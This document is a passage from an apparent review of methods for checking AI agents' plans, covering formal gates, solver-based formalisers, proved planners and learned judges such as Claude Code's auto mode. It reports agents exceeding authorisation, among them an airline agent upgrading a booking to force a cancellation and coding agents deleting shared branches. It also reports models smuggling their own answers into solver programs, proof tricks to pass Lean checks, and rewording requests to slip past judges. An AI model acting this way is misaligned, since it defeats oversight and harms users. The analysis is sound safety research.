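| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 18.6 |

The largest gain, for Opus on the retail tasks, came mostly from getting the model to make changes it had left undone. Without a plan, Opus made the expected change to the records in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it passed 23 customers to a human. In one run it made 11 lookups, correctly identified everything needed for an ordinary exchange, and then transferred the customer to a human without making it. With a plan that named the call to make, Opus made the change in every such task, which a gate that only blocks calls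 could not have achieved.

On Toolathlon, two models completed fewer tasks with SOTERIA than with no gate: Opus fell from 13 to 8 and Haiku from 7 to 4. But both completed more tasks without breaking a rule, with Opus rising from 5 to 8 and Haiku from 2 to 4. One rule requires the agent to read back every file it writes, so a run that produced a correct file without rereading it counts as a violation. A user who cared only about the file would have done better with the ungated Opus.

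### How much of the gain comes from proof

He and colleagues also added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The first row below repeats the ungated result from the main experiment.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success within the rules | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success within the rules | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, no gate | 34% | 29 | 28% | 25 |
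| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| + verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| + sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| + runtime monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Writing a plan helped, which partly answers Meijer's question. Verifying the plan added one completed task for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini, partly because, without a monitor, the agent could ignore a correct plan. Adding the monitor brought the largest improvement for Gemini and tied with the unverified plan for the largest improvement for GPT-5.4-mini. He and colleagues didn't test the monitor with an unverified plan, so their results don't show how much the proof adds beyond having a plan and a monitor.

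SOTERIA's lead over its rivals is also less certain than it appears in the main table, where each figure comes from a single attempt per task. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. SOTERIA still had 100% conformance in all five runs, compared with 91.2% for AgentSpec.

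That 100% was measured with the same formulas the gate enforces, so a mistake in a formula would make the gate permit a bad action and the evaluation overlook it. In one ungated run, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, yet their published cancellation formulas require only an earlier lookup showing business class, an unflown booking and a matching reservation number. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and ran the flown check would satisfy them all.

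The compensation rules have a similar gap. The policy grants $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in both cases. A family of three with a delayed flight could receive $300 instead of $150 without a recorded violation.

Writing the formulas took a few hours for each benchmark, which is little work if the company can reuse them for every later task. A language model drafted them, and people compared them with the policy clause by clause. There were 24 for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added others, so the final rules were informed by the tasks used to test them. A company writing rules for future customers wouldn't have that advantage.

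In the conversational tasks, SOTERIA is expensive because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Opus, adding the gate raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80 and of a retail task from $0.37 to $0.64. Cost per task completed within the rules is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the gate raised the airline cost from about $0.61 to $0.90 but lowered the retail cost from about $0.80 to $0.71. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and there SOTERIA was cheaper than the ungated agent with all four models. Opus's average fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because the plan reduced wasted steps.

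### Checking the workflow once

AgentProof checks the flowcharts that some developers write to control agents. It needs to run only once per chart, before any customer uses the agent, and it extracts the charts automatically from four common frameworks for building agents (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, *Agentproof*, 2026).

In the AgentProof paper's example, an agent sorts emails into urgent and normal, drafts a reply and sends it. A developer adds a drafting step for normal emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so those replies are never sent and no error appears. A runtime monitor misses this because there is no action to block. AgentProof finds the dead-end step and returns the path that leads to it.

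That is one of six structural checks. Others look for exits that no run can reach and loops that no run can leave. The tool can also test whether a human always reviews a sensitive action, by deleting every human step from the chart and checking whether the action is still reachable. If it is, some path avoids review. In one of the frameworks, the tool recognises human steps by looking for "human" in their names, so it can miss a reviewer whose name doesn't include the word.

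Xavier and colleagues ran AgentProof on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, and ten had no human step. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes, so these figures don't measure how common such defects are. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence "Very Low".

AgentProof can also check rules about order by combining the chart with an automaton, as a model checker does. However, its automaton for the rule "after a, eventually b" reports a violation only if a happens a second time before b does. A workflow that drafts one email and sends it without the required review therefore passes, even though whole-plan checking should catch this kind of missing later step. A check at the end of each path would catch it.

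The tool also follows every arrow, even in combinations that the agent's conditions rule out, so it may flag paths that no run can take.

### Agents that don't commit to a plan

Dantas and colleagues include among the field's open problems agents that choose their steps as they go, because these agents have no finished plan to check. A coding agent looking for a bug, for example, can't list its edits before it has seen the failing test.

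Agents that announce a plan often depart from it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave three models' plans to an ordinary agent loop, which was free to follow them or not. The agent carried out all the checkable steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, with extra steps allowed in between. Longer plans were followed less often. On software repairs, Qwen3.6 followed 22% of its plans with four or five steps and 6% of those with eight to ten.

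One reply is to enforce the plan with ordinary code. Oota and colleagues built a separate executor for each of four planning styles. Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. The best style on ALFWorld carried out several candidate plans and kept the most promising result. An airline can't try out several cancellations, so it would gain less than the ALFWorld result suggests.

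The quality of a plan also matters more when the plan is enforced. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent and found that a standard plan helped, as did periodic reminders of it, but a poor plan was worse than no plan. Proving that a plan obeys the rules doesn't prove that it is a good way to do the task.

Another reply is to plan again whenever the situation changes, as SOTERIA does after each customer message. A plan can also leave a step open. SOTERIA lets the planner delegate a judgement to the language model and state a condition the answer must meet. For example, the model may choose any flights as long as it picks at least one and each has enough seats. The proof assumes the condition holds. The system checks this during the run, retries a few times if the answer fails, and halts if it still fails.

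A check on the plan before it runs and a check at runtime can also divide the work. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce 28 security policies from an existing runtime system as checks on the plan, and fully covered 22. The others depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file, so the runtime check still handles them. The two checks gave the same outcome on 81 of 97 tasks.

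These replies suit customer service better than debugging. A coding agent's natural plan is a loop of editing and testing until the tests pass, and SOTERIA rejects loops. *CaMeLoT* can check some loops by letting the model of the plan repeat them any number of times, but it excludes open-ended ones like this. Even if a checker accepted the loop, the plan would leave most of the work to one open step, so the proof would cover little more than the order of editing and testing. A runtime monitor would still have to check the commands the agent runs inside that step.

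## The case for having a solver write the plan or a prover certify the program

A language model may need many attempts to write a plan that passes a checker, and it may never succeed. SOTERIA's planner, for example, often failed when it had to write whole plans itself. Some researchers therefore have the language model only translate the request into a formal problem, and a solver or planner then searches for the plan. A language model in this role is called a formaliser.

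A sound solver's plan is correct by construction, meaning that it satisfies every constraint in the problem and needs no separate check against them. Given enough time, a complete solver also finds a plan if one exists and can otherwise prove that none does, whereas a language model's repeated failures do not show that the request was impossible.

### A trip on a budget

Suppose a traveller in Lisbon wants to visit Rome and then Vienna, leaving on Monday and returning on Friday. The budget for flights and hotels is €1,000, and the traveller wants to see an art museum in Vienna. The system looks up prices and finds that the flight to Rome costs €130 and the flight home €210. A hotel costs €150 a night in Rome and €100 a night in Vienna. The flight from Rome to Vienna costs €180 on Tuesday, €240 on Wednesday and €120 on Thursday.

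The language model numbers the days from 0 (Monday) to 4 (Friday) and introduces a variable for the day of each flight, $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. It writes $p(d_1)$ for the price of the middle flight and $m$ for the museum. The constraints, each with a label, are:

- Dates: $d_0 = 0$ and $d_2 = 4$.
- Order: $d_0 < d_1 < d_2$.
- Budget: $130 + p(d_1) + 210 + 150\,(d_1 - d_0) + 100\,(d_2 - d_1) \le 1000$.
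- Museum: $m$ is one of Vienna's art museums.

The solver returns $d_1 = 1$, which means flying to Vienna on Tuesday, for a total of €970. No other day works. Thursday has the cheapest flight, but two more nights in Rome bring the total to €1,010.

Now the traveller asks for at least two nights in Rome, which adds the constraint $d_1 - d_0 \ge 2$. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", with a core that contains the dates, the budget, the two nights, the prices and the order of the flights. The museum is not in the core, so the language model can tell the traveller that giving up the museum won't help.

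The core doesn't show by how much the wishes conflict. To find that, the system removes the budget limit and asks the solver for the cheapest trip, which costs €1,010. It can then offer the traveller a choice of spending €10 more, staying one night in Rome, or flying home on Thursday, which would bring the total to €980 if the fare is the same that day.

### From LLM+P to travel requests

The current version of this approach began with *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which argued that language models are bad at planning but good at translating, and that writing PDDL is a kind of translation. A PDDL task has a domain file, which defines the actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In LLM+P, a human expert writes the domain file once. For each request, GPT-4 writes the problem file, with one worked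 example in its prompt. The planner Fast Downward then finds a plan, and GPT-4 translates it into English.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The table gives the percentage of tasks with a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest.

| Domain | GPT-4 plans directly | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0 | 100 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 30 | 90 |
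| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50 | 100 |
| Storage (moving crates into a depot) | 25 | 85 |
| Termes (building with blocks) | 0 | 20 |
| Tyreworld (changing flat tyres) | 15 | 90 |

Without the worked example, LLM+P solved no problems in any domain. In one attempt, GPT-4 made up a name for a fact and forgot to state that a block was on the table. Even with the example, most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, GPT-4 left out which tiles were connected, so the planner found no plan. Such a failure does little harm because the user gets no plan rather than a wrong one.

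In LLM+P, the expert's domain file sets the rules, but travellers also have rules of their own. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn travel requests into SMT problems. The model first writes the setup steps in English, such as "Assert first transportation happens at first day". It then turns each step into Python code that looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and adds constraints to Z3. The prompts use three worked examples.

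With Claude 3 Opus, this system satisfied every constraint on 93.9% of the 1,000 test requests in TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States. GPT-4 did so on 4.4% when it wrote plans directly with all the travel data in its prompt. OpenAI's o1-preview, then the strongest reasoning model, scored 10% on a smaller set of requests. LLM-Modulo, which has outside critics check a language model's plans and send them back for repair, reached 65% with o1-preview.

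The solver did not remove every error. With Claude, the system delivered 954 plans, of which 939 were correct. The other 15 satisfied the constraints given to Z3 but not those in the benchmark, so the translation was probably at fault. With Mistral Large, a weaker model, the system delivered only 699 plans, of which 678 were correct. The weaker translator often left the user without a plan but seldom produced a wrong one.

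Hao and colleagues also wrote 39 international trip requests with conflicting wishes, such as a non-stop flight on a route that has none. They simulated one traveller who accepted every suggestion and five who each refused to give up one particular wish, and gave the system ten rounds to find a compromise. It succeeded 78.6% of the time with the solver's explanation of the conflict and 63.7% without it. The language model with no solver succeeded 25.2% of the time, but it had only one round, so the results are not directly comparable.

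Solving took 38 seconds on average, but the solver reached its 30-minute limit on 1.3% of the TravelPlanner requests.

### Planner against formaliser

Newer models plan much better by themselves, so a solver may no longer be worth using. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) compared models planning alone with models using a solver on 100 problems from BlocksWorld and 100 from CoinCollector, in which a player searches a house for a coin. They added one sentence to each problem, such as "You must visit the corridor before the pantry."

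The formalisers wrote in four languages. In ordinary PDDL, the corridor rule requires a new fact that records whether the player has been in the corridor and a new precondition on moving. PDDL3 extends PDDL with a section for rules about the whole run. In LTL, the rule takes one line. For SMT, the models wrote Python code that calls Z3. The table gives the percentage of correct plans on the first attempt, before and after adding the constraint.

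| Method | BlocksWorld, Gemini 3 Flash | BlocksWorld, DeepSeek-R1 | CoinCollector, Gemini 3 Flash | CoinCollector, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct plan | 98 → 59 | 91 → 54 | 93 → 57 | 89 → 49 |
| PDDL | 97 → 60 | 69 → 40 | 90 → 52 | 65 → 26 |
| PDDL3 | 95 → 58 | 61 → 29 | 93 → 48 | 54 → 21 |
| SMT | 42 → 24 | 2 → 0 | 75 → 40 | 45 → 23 |
| LTL | not tested | not tested | 97 → 36 | 100 → 44 |

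Adding one sentence sharply reduced every method's performance, and no formal language clearly outperformed direct planning on the first attempt. Languages with built-in support for rules about order did not help. PDDL3 produced more syntax errors than PDDL, probably because it appears less often in models' training data. The LTL figures are not strictly comparable because Huang and colleagues left out constraints that change the starting state.

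Formalisers improved when they worked in stages. Gemini wrote PDDL without the constraint, edited it to add the constraint, and then made up to three attempts to fix errors reported by the tools. This raised its score on constrained BlocksWorld problems to 76%, compared with 59% when it wrote plans directly. On CoinCollector, both approaches scored 57%.

The SMT scores seem to conflict with the success of Hao and colleagues, who also used Z3. One likely reason for the difference is that planning a trip mostly involves choosing flights and hotels whose prices and dates add up, whereas stacking blocks changes the state at every step, so the formula has to track every fact at each moment. Hao and colleagues also gave their models much more detailed examples.

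Having a language model translate a problem into PDDL for a solver helps most when the model can't plan well. On 50-block problems with no added constraint, DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode solved 4% directly and 48% through PDDL, while Gemini solved 97% directly and 72% through PDDL. When Huang and colleagues replaced all the names in BlocksWorld with meaningless ones, the same DeepSeek model solved 1% directly and 99% through PDDL. Adding a constraint cut the PDDL result to 19%.

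These scores count a syntax error and a wrong plan as the same failure, but the two are very different for an acceptance gate. A file the planner can't read never produces a plan, whereas a wrong plan written directly by a model looks like any other. After the models revised their files, though, most of the remaining errors were semantic ones, which can produce wrong plans.

Better tools have since widened the formaliser's lead on some tasks. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes the domain file as well as the problem file. It is given a short task description and the names of the actions, and must work out their preconditions and effects. It can check its syntax, run Fast Downward and read a report on why planning failed. A second language model, which does not see the PDDL, compares the resulting plan with the original description. In a puzzle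 with rings on pegs, for example, it can detect that a plan moves a ring from underneath another.

PDDLCoder solved 95 of 106 problems from four domains, with plans of up to 557 steps. The best direct planner solved 79, and the best adaptation of earlier formalisers solved 48. A simulator with the true rules ran every plan, so an agent could not raise its score by writing an easier version of the problem.

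Translating a large problem is also easier in pieces. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open-weight model, correctly translated 30% of problems with 100 blocks when it read the whole description, and all of them when it received one sentence at a time and wrote one line of PDDL for each. The study compared the PDDL files with correct ones because the planner ran out of time as the problems became more complex, which suggests that at that size the search can be harder than the translation.

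### When the language model solves the problem anyway

The guarantee depends on the solver doing the solving. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,000 attempts by three open-weight reasoning models at scheduling, logic puzzles and block stacking. The prompts told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of attempts the model tried out answers in its reasoning before writing the formal program. This took up 24% of the reasoning text.

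Most of this effort was wasted but did no harm, because the program then searched for the answer independently. But 9% of the programs that ran took something from the model's own answer. Of these 163 programs, 47 printed an answer, 88 fixed some decisions in advance, and 28 searched in an order that led to the model's answer. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently. When the model's answer is right, testing the output can't distinguish a program that printed it from one that searched independently.

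In the trip example, a program with a decision fixed in advance might contain the line $d_1 = 1$ because the model had already worked out that Tuesday was best. If the traveller then raised the budget and asked for two nights in Rome, the solver would return "unsatisfiable" for a trip that is possible, and the unsatisfiable core would contain a constraint the traveller never mentioned.

Warnings in the prompt reduced this behaviour by about a quarter. Replacing the actual times and names in the prompt with placeholders, and giving the program the values only when it ran, eliminated 97% of the solving with no loss of accuracy. The model no longer had the values it needed to work out the answer itself.

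### A program with a proof

A solver has to search again for every new problem, and it may time out. For recurring tasks, a program that solves the whole class of problems would avoid both difficulties, if somebody could prove that it always works. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had a language model write both the programs and the proofs.

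In Spanner, one of their 13 domains, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where there are loose nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each can tighten only one nut. A program that has him pick up every spanner on the way and then tighten the nuts one by one works for any number of nuts and any length of path. A program that sent him straight to the gate would fail, because he couldn't go back for the spanners.

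Stein and colleagues use Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. Dafny passes most of the proving to an SMT solver, whereas in Lean somebody has to write the proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it. The system works as follows:

1. An ordinary program translates the PDDL domain into Lean, so no language model can alter the rules of the world.
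2. The language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, writes a function *solve* that takes a starting state $s$ and a goal $g$ and returns a plan.
3. The system runs *solve* on six small problems, and the model fixes any errors.
4. The model writes a proof that *solve* works on every valid problem, and the kernel accepts or rejects it.

With $\pi$ standing for the plan that *solve* returns, the theorem is:

$$\forall s, g:\;\; \text{ValidInit}(s) \wedge \text{ValidGoal}(s, g) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{ValidPlan}(\pi, s) \wedge \text{SatisfiesGoal}(\text{run}(\pi, s), g)$$

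The theorem is that if the starting state and the goal are valid, then the agent can carry out every action in the plan, and the goal is true at the end. The user defines "valid", which in Spanner means that there are at least as many spanners as nuts and the path doesn't contain a loop. If the user forgot the condition on spanners, the theorem would be false, since no plan can tighten three nuts with two spanners. Contradictory conditions would be worse, because they would make the theorem true of any program.

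The system produced a program and a complete proof for 12 of the 13 domains, taking 9 to 54 minutes for each. For seven domains, the model wrote the whole proof within four versions. For the other six, it replied that the proof was too complex to write at once, so Stein and colleagues had it sketch the proof as smaller lemmas and repair them one at a time. This worked for five of the six. In the sixth, Transport, the program solved every test problem, but the model failed to prove that it always would.

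These proofs cover loops, which SOTERIA has to reject. They don't show that AI can write provably correct planners in general, though. Stein and colleagues started from strategies that earlier work had already found, and people had checked nearly all of them by hand. The domains are standard benchmarks in which the program is given the whole starting state and every action has a predictable outcome. The theorem also doesn't cover plan length, so a proved program may produce longer plans than necessary.

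A language model may also try to get a proof accepted without proving the theorem. It could weaken the theorem by redefining a symbol, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. Stein and colleagues therefore reject custom notation, require the exact original theorem, allow only Lean's standard axioms, and recheck the finished file from scratch. A gate that relied on the words "proof accepted" would need the same precautions.

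Language models also write verified code outside planning. Stein and colleagues describe systems for Rust in which a model revises its program using error messages from the verifier Verus until the proof succeeds. SOTERIA's planner works in much the same way with Dafny. Scores on Lean benchmarks call for some caution because recent work found loopholes in how the benchmarks test proofs.

### Errors in the formal problem

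The main objection to all these methods is that they move the error from the plan into the formal problem, where a solver can make it worse. Suppose the language model leaves the hotels out of the budget constraint and asks for the cheapest trip. The solver picks the Thursday flight and reports a total of €460, but the real cost is €1,010, which is over budget. Because the faulty formula treats the three nights in expensive Rome as free, the solver tends to pick a plan that benefits from the mistake.

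The damage an error does depends on what the model adds or leaves out. If it leaves out a fact, as GPT-4 did with the floor tiles, the planner usually finds no plan. If it adds a constraint the user never asked for, the solver may reject a possible trip, but the unsat core can reveal the extra constraint. If it leaves out a constraint, the solver returns a plausible plan with no sign that anything is missing. Anyone reviewing a formal problem should therefore look mainly for missing constraints.

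Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, argue that only the user can do this review, because only the user knows what the request meant. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up servers. It adds a step between the prompt and the proof, a formal query that reads almost like English, such as `install zsh; set default shell for user="dev" to zsh`. The user confirms the query, and Astrogator then checks the AI-written program against it.

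The query has to be easy to read but also precise. The request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying within the server, from the controlling machine to the server, or the other way round. All six language models tested assumed the file was on the controlling machine, which was not the intended meaning. A formal query can name the machine. It leaves out details that users are unlikely to know, such as the name of the numpy package on each operating system, and Astrogator looks these up in a database written by hand.

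Councilman and colleagues tested Astrogator on 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, written by GPT-4 and five smaller open-weight models. Tests on real systems and some manual checking found that 334 were correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). About 80% of the programs it accepted were correct, compared with 26.5% of all the programs.

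Astrogator accepted the other 70 incorrect programs, and 49 of them came from a single task, copying a file within the server. Many programs copied it from the controlling machine instead. Astrogator accepted them because they would work if that machine had a file with the same contents. It listed this assumption in its output, where a user could have rejected it, but the programs still counted as accepted in the test. In seven other cases the program did something extra and harmful, such as overwriting a file that it should have created only if it was missing.

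Councilman and colleagues wrote the formal queries themselves, so the experiment measures how well Astrogator checks a program against a good query, not how often a language model would write a good query or a user would notice a bad one. They also expect the approach to suit specialised languages better than general ones like Python, where a query would have to cover far more concepts.

The damage also depends on which parts of the formal problem the language model writes. In PDDLCoder the model writes the preconditions of the actions, so if it omits the rule that a ring can't move from under another, the planner can return a plan that makes that move. In LLM+P an expert writes the preconditions. An airline that used LLM+P could put the flown check and the 24-hour rule into the cancellation action, and misreading a passenger's request could not remove them. The airline would also have to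 take the starting state from its own records, since a problem file that wrongly listed a flown booking as unflown would satisfy every precondition.

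## The case for learned judges instead of formal checks

Every method described so far needs written rules, and nobody has written them for most of the work people give to agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a programmer who tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning old versions of the code on the programmer's own machine. The agent deletes branches on the company's shared server instead. A solver couldn't tell from the command alone whether the deletion was right, because that depends on what the programmer meant. A second language model, called a judge in this role, can read the request, notice that it is vague and that the deletion is irreversible, and refuse to allow it.

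Formal gates already depend on language models to interpret context. When an insured passenger asks to cancel late and writes that their daughter has a fever and the doctor has told them not to fly, the monitor built by Winston and colleagues uses a language model to decide whether the illness exception applies. If the airline trusts the model with that judgment, it could let the model make the whole decision without formulas.

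Formal models also leave out conditions that seem too obvious to write down. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, give the example of a robot's plan for making tea that heats the water, prepares a cup and pours, but never adds any tea. A validator would accept this plan unless somebody had made tea in the cup a precondition of pouring. In their system, a language model examines each action together with up to five actions on either side, and it can insert a missing step, move a misplaced one or delete a duplicate. An exact check can also pass plans that are valid but poor. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), plans written by language models trailed plans found by search by 9.8 percentage points even on tasks where every written plan passed validation. Some of the valid plans had extra steps or put steps in a bad order.

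When developers can't fully specify what a program should do, they usually write tests. Someone who can't define correct behavior for every refund can still write down that a fare of €100 with a limit of €60 means payments of €60 and €40. Tests need a safe place to run, however, while a learned judge can review an action before it happens.

### A judge in daily use

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a judge as a gate. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder pass automatically. For anything else, such as most shell commands, the judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user authorised the action. It never sees the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a bad action. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags get a slower second check, with written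 reasoning.

The judge blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted something dangerous that the user didn't want.

That miss rate is poor compared with a proof, but the usual alternative in Claude Code is a person approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers in which the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of the time. The gap is very large, though Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code.

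Claude Code did much worse on a harder, outside test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the test, which placed targets that the user had authorised next to similar ones that the user had not. Claude Code let through 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked about 20% of the authorised ones. The judge never sees some of the unauthorised actions, but it missed 70% of those it did see. These results are compatible with Anthropic's, since Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work and this benchmark tests the limits of what a user has allowed.

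### Reviewing a whole plan

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, had language models review complete action sequences for household tasks and report "up to 90% recall and 100% precision". Recall is the share of real errors the judge flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were real errors. No single judge reached both figures. The table gives each judge's range across four different models that revised the plans.

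| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 75–81% | 89–93% |

Gemini 2.5 gave the best balance of recall and precision, while a simple rule-based checker had only 22% recall and 71% precision. But the plans were recordings of people controlling a simulated robot, and the researchers labelled the 1,408 actions by hand. Many of the errors were wasted effort, such as picking up a remote control while cooking, which an acceptance gate has little reason to block. The judges also had trouble connecting distant steps. They overlooked objects that the robot picked up long before it needed them, and one judge deleted the step that placed a second plate because it looked like a repeat of the first. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias.

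### From poor critics to useful ones

The first tests of models judging their own plans went badly. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), GPT-4 wrote plans for stacking blocks and then judged them. It accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 criticise and revise its own answers in a loop, up to 15 times. The loop lowered its score on three of four kinds of problem. On colouring a graph so that no two neighbours match, accuracy fell from 16% to 2%, because GPT-4 as judge rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and then replaced good answers with bad ones. On block stacking, accuracy rose from 40% to 55%, but an exact validator in the same loop raised it to 87%. GPT-4 reached 72% without any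 criticism by making 25 fresh attempts at each problem and using the validator to pick out a correct one.

Results have changed with better prompts and newer models. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) tested models from October 2024. Self-criticism raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3% on problems with three to five blocks, close to the 91.5% it reached when an exact validator gave the feedback.

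The instructions made most of the difference. On problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini improved only from 56.1% to 57.5% when the prompt just asked it to verify the plan and reason about it. It improved from 55.7% to 79.5% when the prompt defined every action and told it to check each action's preconditions in turn and write out the resulting state. In effect, the model was carrying out a validator's procedure in words. Its most common remaining error was accepting wrong plans, and it rarely rejected correct ones. The result is weaker evidence for judges than it first appears, because requests like "clean up old branches" lack the exact rules that block stacking has.

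### Models that plan as well as planners

Supporters of judges also cite how quickly models have learned to plan. They argue that a model that can write a correct 200-step plan should be able to recognise a faulty one. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new PDDL problems from eight domains of an international planning competition. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best classical planner in the study, which solved 234 with 30 minutes for each problem. When random strings replaced all the names, so that models could not rely on the meanings of words like "truck", Gemini still solved 231.

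An exact validator, VAL, checked each of those plans and discarded any that failed, so the 245 is the combined score of Gemini and VAL. Gemini failed on the other 115 problems, and the study did not measure whether it could have identified its own bad plans.

Results also vary a good deal with the set-up. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) described tasks in ordinary language and used hidden PDDL only to score the answers. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan. When agents acted step by step, and one impossible action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. Adding a critic gave no improvement over the plain agent. Models recognised an impossible task in under 10% of attempts, which matters for a gate because "no acceptable plan exists" is sometimes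 the right verdict. The four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small, old model, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest models.

### What an error rate costs

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, of which 10 are unsafe. A judge catches 95% of unsafe actions and wrongly blocks 2% of safe ones. On average, it misses $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$ unsafe actions and blocks $990 \times 0.02 = 19.8$ safe ones. If the misses are independent, about 40% of such 1,000-action batches contain at least one miss ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$). This is less than half because some batches contain two or more.

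This judge blocks 9.5 unsafe actions and 19.8 safe ones, so about two in three of its blocks are mistakes. If only one action in 1,000 were unsafe, about 20 of every 21 blocks would be mistakes, even though the judge's error rates would be the same.

The table compares this judge with Anthropic's measured rates and with an exact gate. The exact gate is assumed to have rules that never forbid a safe action and a solver that always returns an answer.

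| Gate | Unsafe actions missed (of 10) | Safe actions stopped (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 2% | 0.5 | 19.8 |
| Anthropic's judge, quick pass only | 0.7 | 84 |
| Anthropic's judge, both passes | 1.7 | 4 |
| Exact gate, rules cover all 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact gate, rules cover 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Exact gate, rules cover none | 10 | 0 |

Anthropic's two passes show the trade-off in designing a judge. The second pass lets through 80 more safe actions per batch, but also one more unsafe action. The exact gate avoids this trade-off, but it can't catch unsafe actions outside its rules. It misses fewer unsafe actions than a judge that catches 95% of them only if its rules cover more than 95%. Rules for an airline's cancellation desk might cover that many, but rules for a coding agent with shell access probably won't. If both gates check every action and the rules cover six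 of the ten unsafe actions, the judge has four left to catch and misses 0.2 on average, provided it does as well on those four as on the rest.

An exact gate also handles repeated attempts better, because it blocks a forbidden refund every time. With a judge, an attacker can keep rewording the request, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 64% of the time. Claude Code limits this by returning control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. He et al., who call judges easy to deploy "but probabilistic", found that none of the rival gates they tested against SOTERIA, including one based on a language model, kept more than 93% of runs within the rules.

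### Shared blind spots

The arithmetic so far treats the judge's misses as random, but the planner and the judge may be the same model, or models trained on much the same text. If the planner makes a mistake because it misunderstands the task, a judge with the same misunderstanding will approve that mistake every time.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the judge took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The agent presumably read the request the same way, since it attempted the overwrite. Hiding the agent's explanations from the judge keeps the agent from persuading it, but can't help when both models independently misread the user's words.

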